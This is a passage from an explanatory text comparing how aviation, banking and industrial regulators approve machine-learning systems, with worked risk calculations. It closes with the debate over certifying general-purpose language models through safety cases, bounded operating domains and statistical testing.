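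Under its roadmap, the FAA instead prefers to use existing procedures, begin with low-risk functions and learn from real projects. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and will start with learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The company used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only DAL D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, including descriptions of the operating domain, the training data and the test results.

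This case shows that a regulator can approve a learned function without waiting for a new standard. It reveals little about how to approve one at a higher assurance level, because DO-178C does not require anyone to examine the source code at DAL D.

The FAA also worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, the confidence in that estimate and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For conventional software, aviation regulators rejected failure rates and relied on the development process. The FAA's preference for measurement is reasonable for machine learning because decades of experience support DO-178C's process and almost none supports the new one. But measurement will be practical only for modest targets. Testing the runway detector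 on 30,000 approaches is feasible, but the billions of hours of testing needed for a catastrophic failure condition are no easier to complete with a neural network than with ordinary code.

### How banks challenge their models

Banks have relied for decades on statistical models that learn from data, for example to estimate which borrowers will default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. The agencies told banks to validate models before use, keep a list of them and review each one at least once a year.

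Validation has three parts. Reviewers examine whether the design, assumptions and data make sense, compare the model's predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as products and customers change. Suppose that a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers will default, which is 200 people, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, chance alone would usually move the total by about:

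√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

An excess of 60 is more than four times this, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But defaults are not independent, since a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once. So the reviewers have to decide whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed, and whether the model should have allowed for such a change.

SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. A bank validator who finds a serious flaw but cannot stop a profitable model lacks that influence, much like the Boeing representatives who questioned MCAS.

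On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation and effective challenge, but is less demanding. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no fixed interval for reviews. Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its staff. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validating it, with extra limits or monitoring.

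The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. This is a limited change, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 against treating guidance as binding. But supervisors no longer expect an annual review, so a validator who wants to delay a model cannot cite that expectation.

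SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine-learning models. The Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. This avoids applying tests designed for numerical estimates to a system that writes letters, but it gives banks less guidance on generative and agentic AI than on the models they know better. ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, has instead applied its existing rules on algorithmic trading to AI.

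### Factories and process plants

The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, barely covers machine learning. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies applications by what the AI does. It also classifies AI technologies by whether engineers can assure them with existing standards, with additional methods or not at all.

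The report also covers AI that is not part of a safety function but could increase the demands on one. The chemical reactor in an earlier section met its target of one rupture in a million years with cooling that failed 0.2 times a year and a trip that failed 0.0044 of the time. Suppose that the owner installs an AI controller that saves energy but lets the reactor overheat once a year:

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0044 = 0.0000044 ruptures a year

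This is more than four times the target, although nobody has changed the trip. Keeping AI out of the trip is still a good policy, because the trip limits the harm whatever the controller has learned. But the owner must also limit how often the controller creates conditions that require the trip to act.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, goes further for machines such as robots and presses. From 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess any safety component, or any system built into a machine, that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers may assess most other machinery themselves. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the system's behaviour is meant to evolve.

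The regulation allows for safety systems that change after sale, within limits that the manufacturer foresees, whereas EASA does not currently accept learning in service. Many machines, unlike airliners, can stop when something goes wrong. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may dispute whether it covers a model that was trained once and then frozen. Excluding frozen models would exempt most of the systems that regulators in other sectors are willing to consider.

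### The dispute over general-purpose AI

All these regimes assume a system has a particular job. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can draft a contract, write software or advise a pilot, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for. Some researchers want to extend the methods of aviation and nuclear safety to such models. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes that developers should have to justify a model's safety with a structured argument before deploying it. The developer might argue, for example, that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe or that external controls would prevent one.

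Critics reply that a safety argument needs an operating domain, a definition of where and how people will use the system. In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argued that nobody can properly assess the risks of a "general" system without one. She proposed defining a domain for each use, as engineers do for automated vehicles. A hospital might approve a language model only for summarising discharge notes in English, with a doctor checking each summary. This limit answers the objection for that hospital, but the hospital's approval does not cover what others do with the same model.

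Bounded use also makes statistical certification possible. Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer questions about its accounts. If the assistant answers 3,000 representative questions without a serious error, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that its serious error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A strong argument for this test is that it works even if nobody understands the model.

Measuring a system's failure rate depends on an agreed definition of a serious error. Engineers can usually agree on whether a detector found a runway, but experts often disagree about whether financial advice was misleading. If a bank wants to demonstrate a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and two reviewers disagree about 2 per cent of the answers, their disagreement is 20 times the target rate. The bank can narrow the definition to errors that anyone can check, such as a wrong balance or interest rate, but this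 may exclude some of the most harmful answers.

The test questions must also resemble real ones, and some users will deliberately look for questions that make the assistant fail. A fraudster who can try 10,000 variations will probably find one that works, even if ordinary customers see an error only once in 1,000 questions. Hard limits help more than testing against such users. If the assistant cannot transfer money, no question can make it do so, just as a cap on total exposure stops a trading program regardless of what is wrong with it.

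Frequent updates also make approval harder. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly distinguished prime numbers from other numbers 84 per cent of the time in its March version but only 51 per cent in its June version. A customer who had approved the March version for such a task would have had to repeat the approval, although the result does not show that the model had become worse overall. Reviewing 3,000 answers at five minutes each takes 250 hours, so repeating the review for monthly updates would take 3,000 hours a year for one use.

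Supporters of staged approval answer that regulators need not accept every update. The customer can keep an approved version, test its replacement on a small share of the work and then expand its use, as European trading firms must do with new algorithms. Aviation already works this way with frozen models. But the supplier may withdraw the old version, which may also have security faults that the update was meant to correct. A contract could guarantee support for several years, but suppliers would probably charge for it.

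People can also use a general-purpose model without certifying it if something else fully checks its output. EASA's September paper says that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer could therefore ask a language model to draft flight software, and the usual reviews and tests would apply to the code. The checks must be independent because a model that wrote both the code and the tests might misread a requirement the same way twice, as separate teams of human programmers did in the experiment with 27 versions of one program.

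The hardest disagreement is about harm outside any approved use. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive e-mail from a fraudster's, so the defences have to lie elsewhere, for example in e-mail filters. This is convincing for e-mail, where such defences already exist, but less so for a model that could help someone design a weapon, because the defences may be weak and one success could be disastrous. Certifying the hospital's summaries or the bank's assistant would not reduce that risk, which depends on what the model can do and who has access to it.
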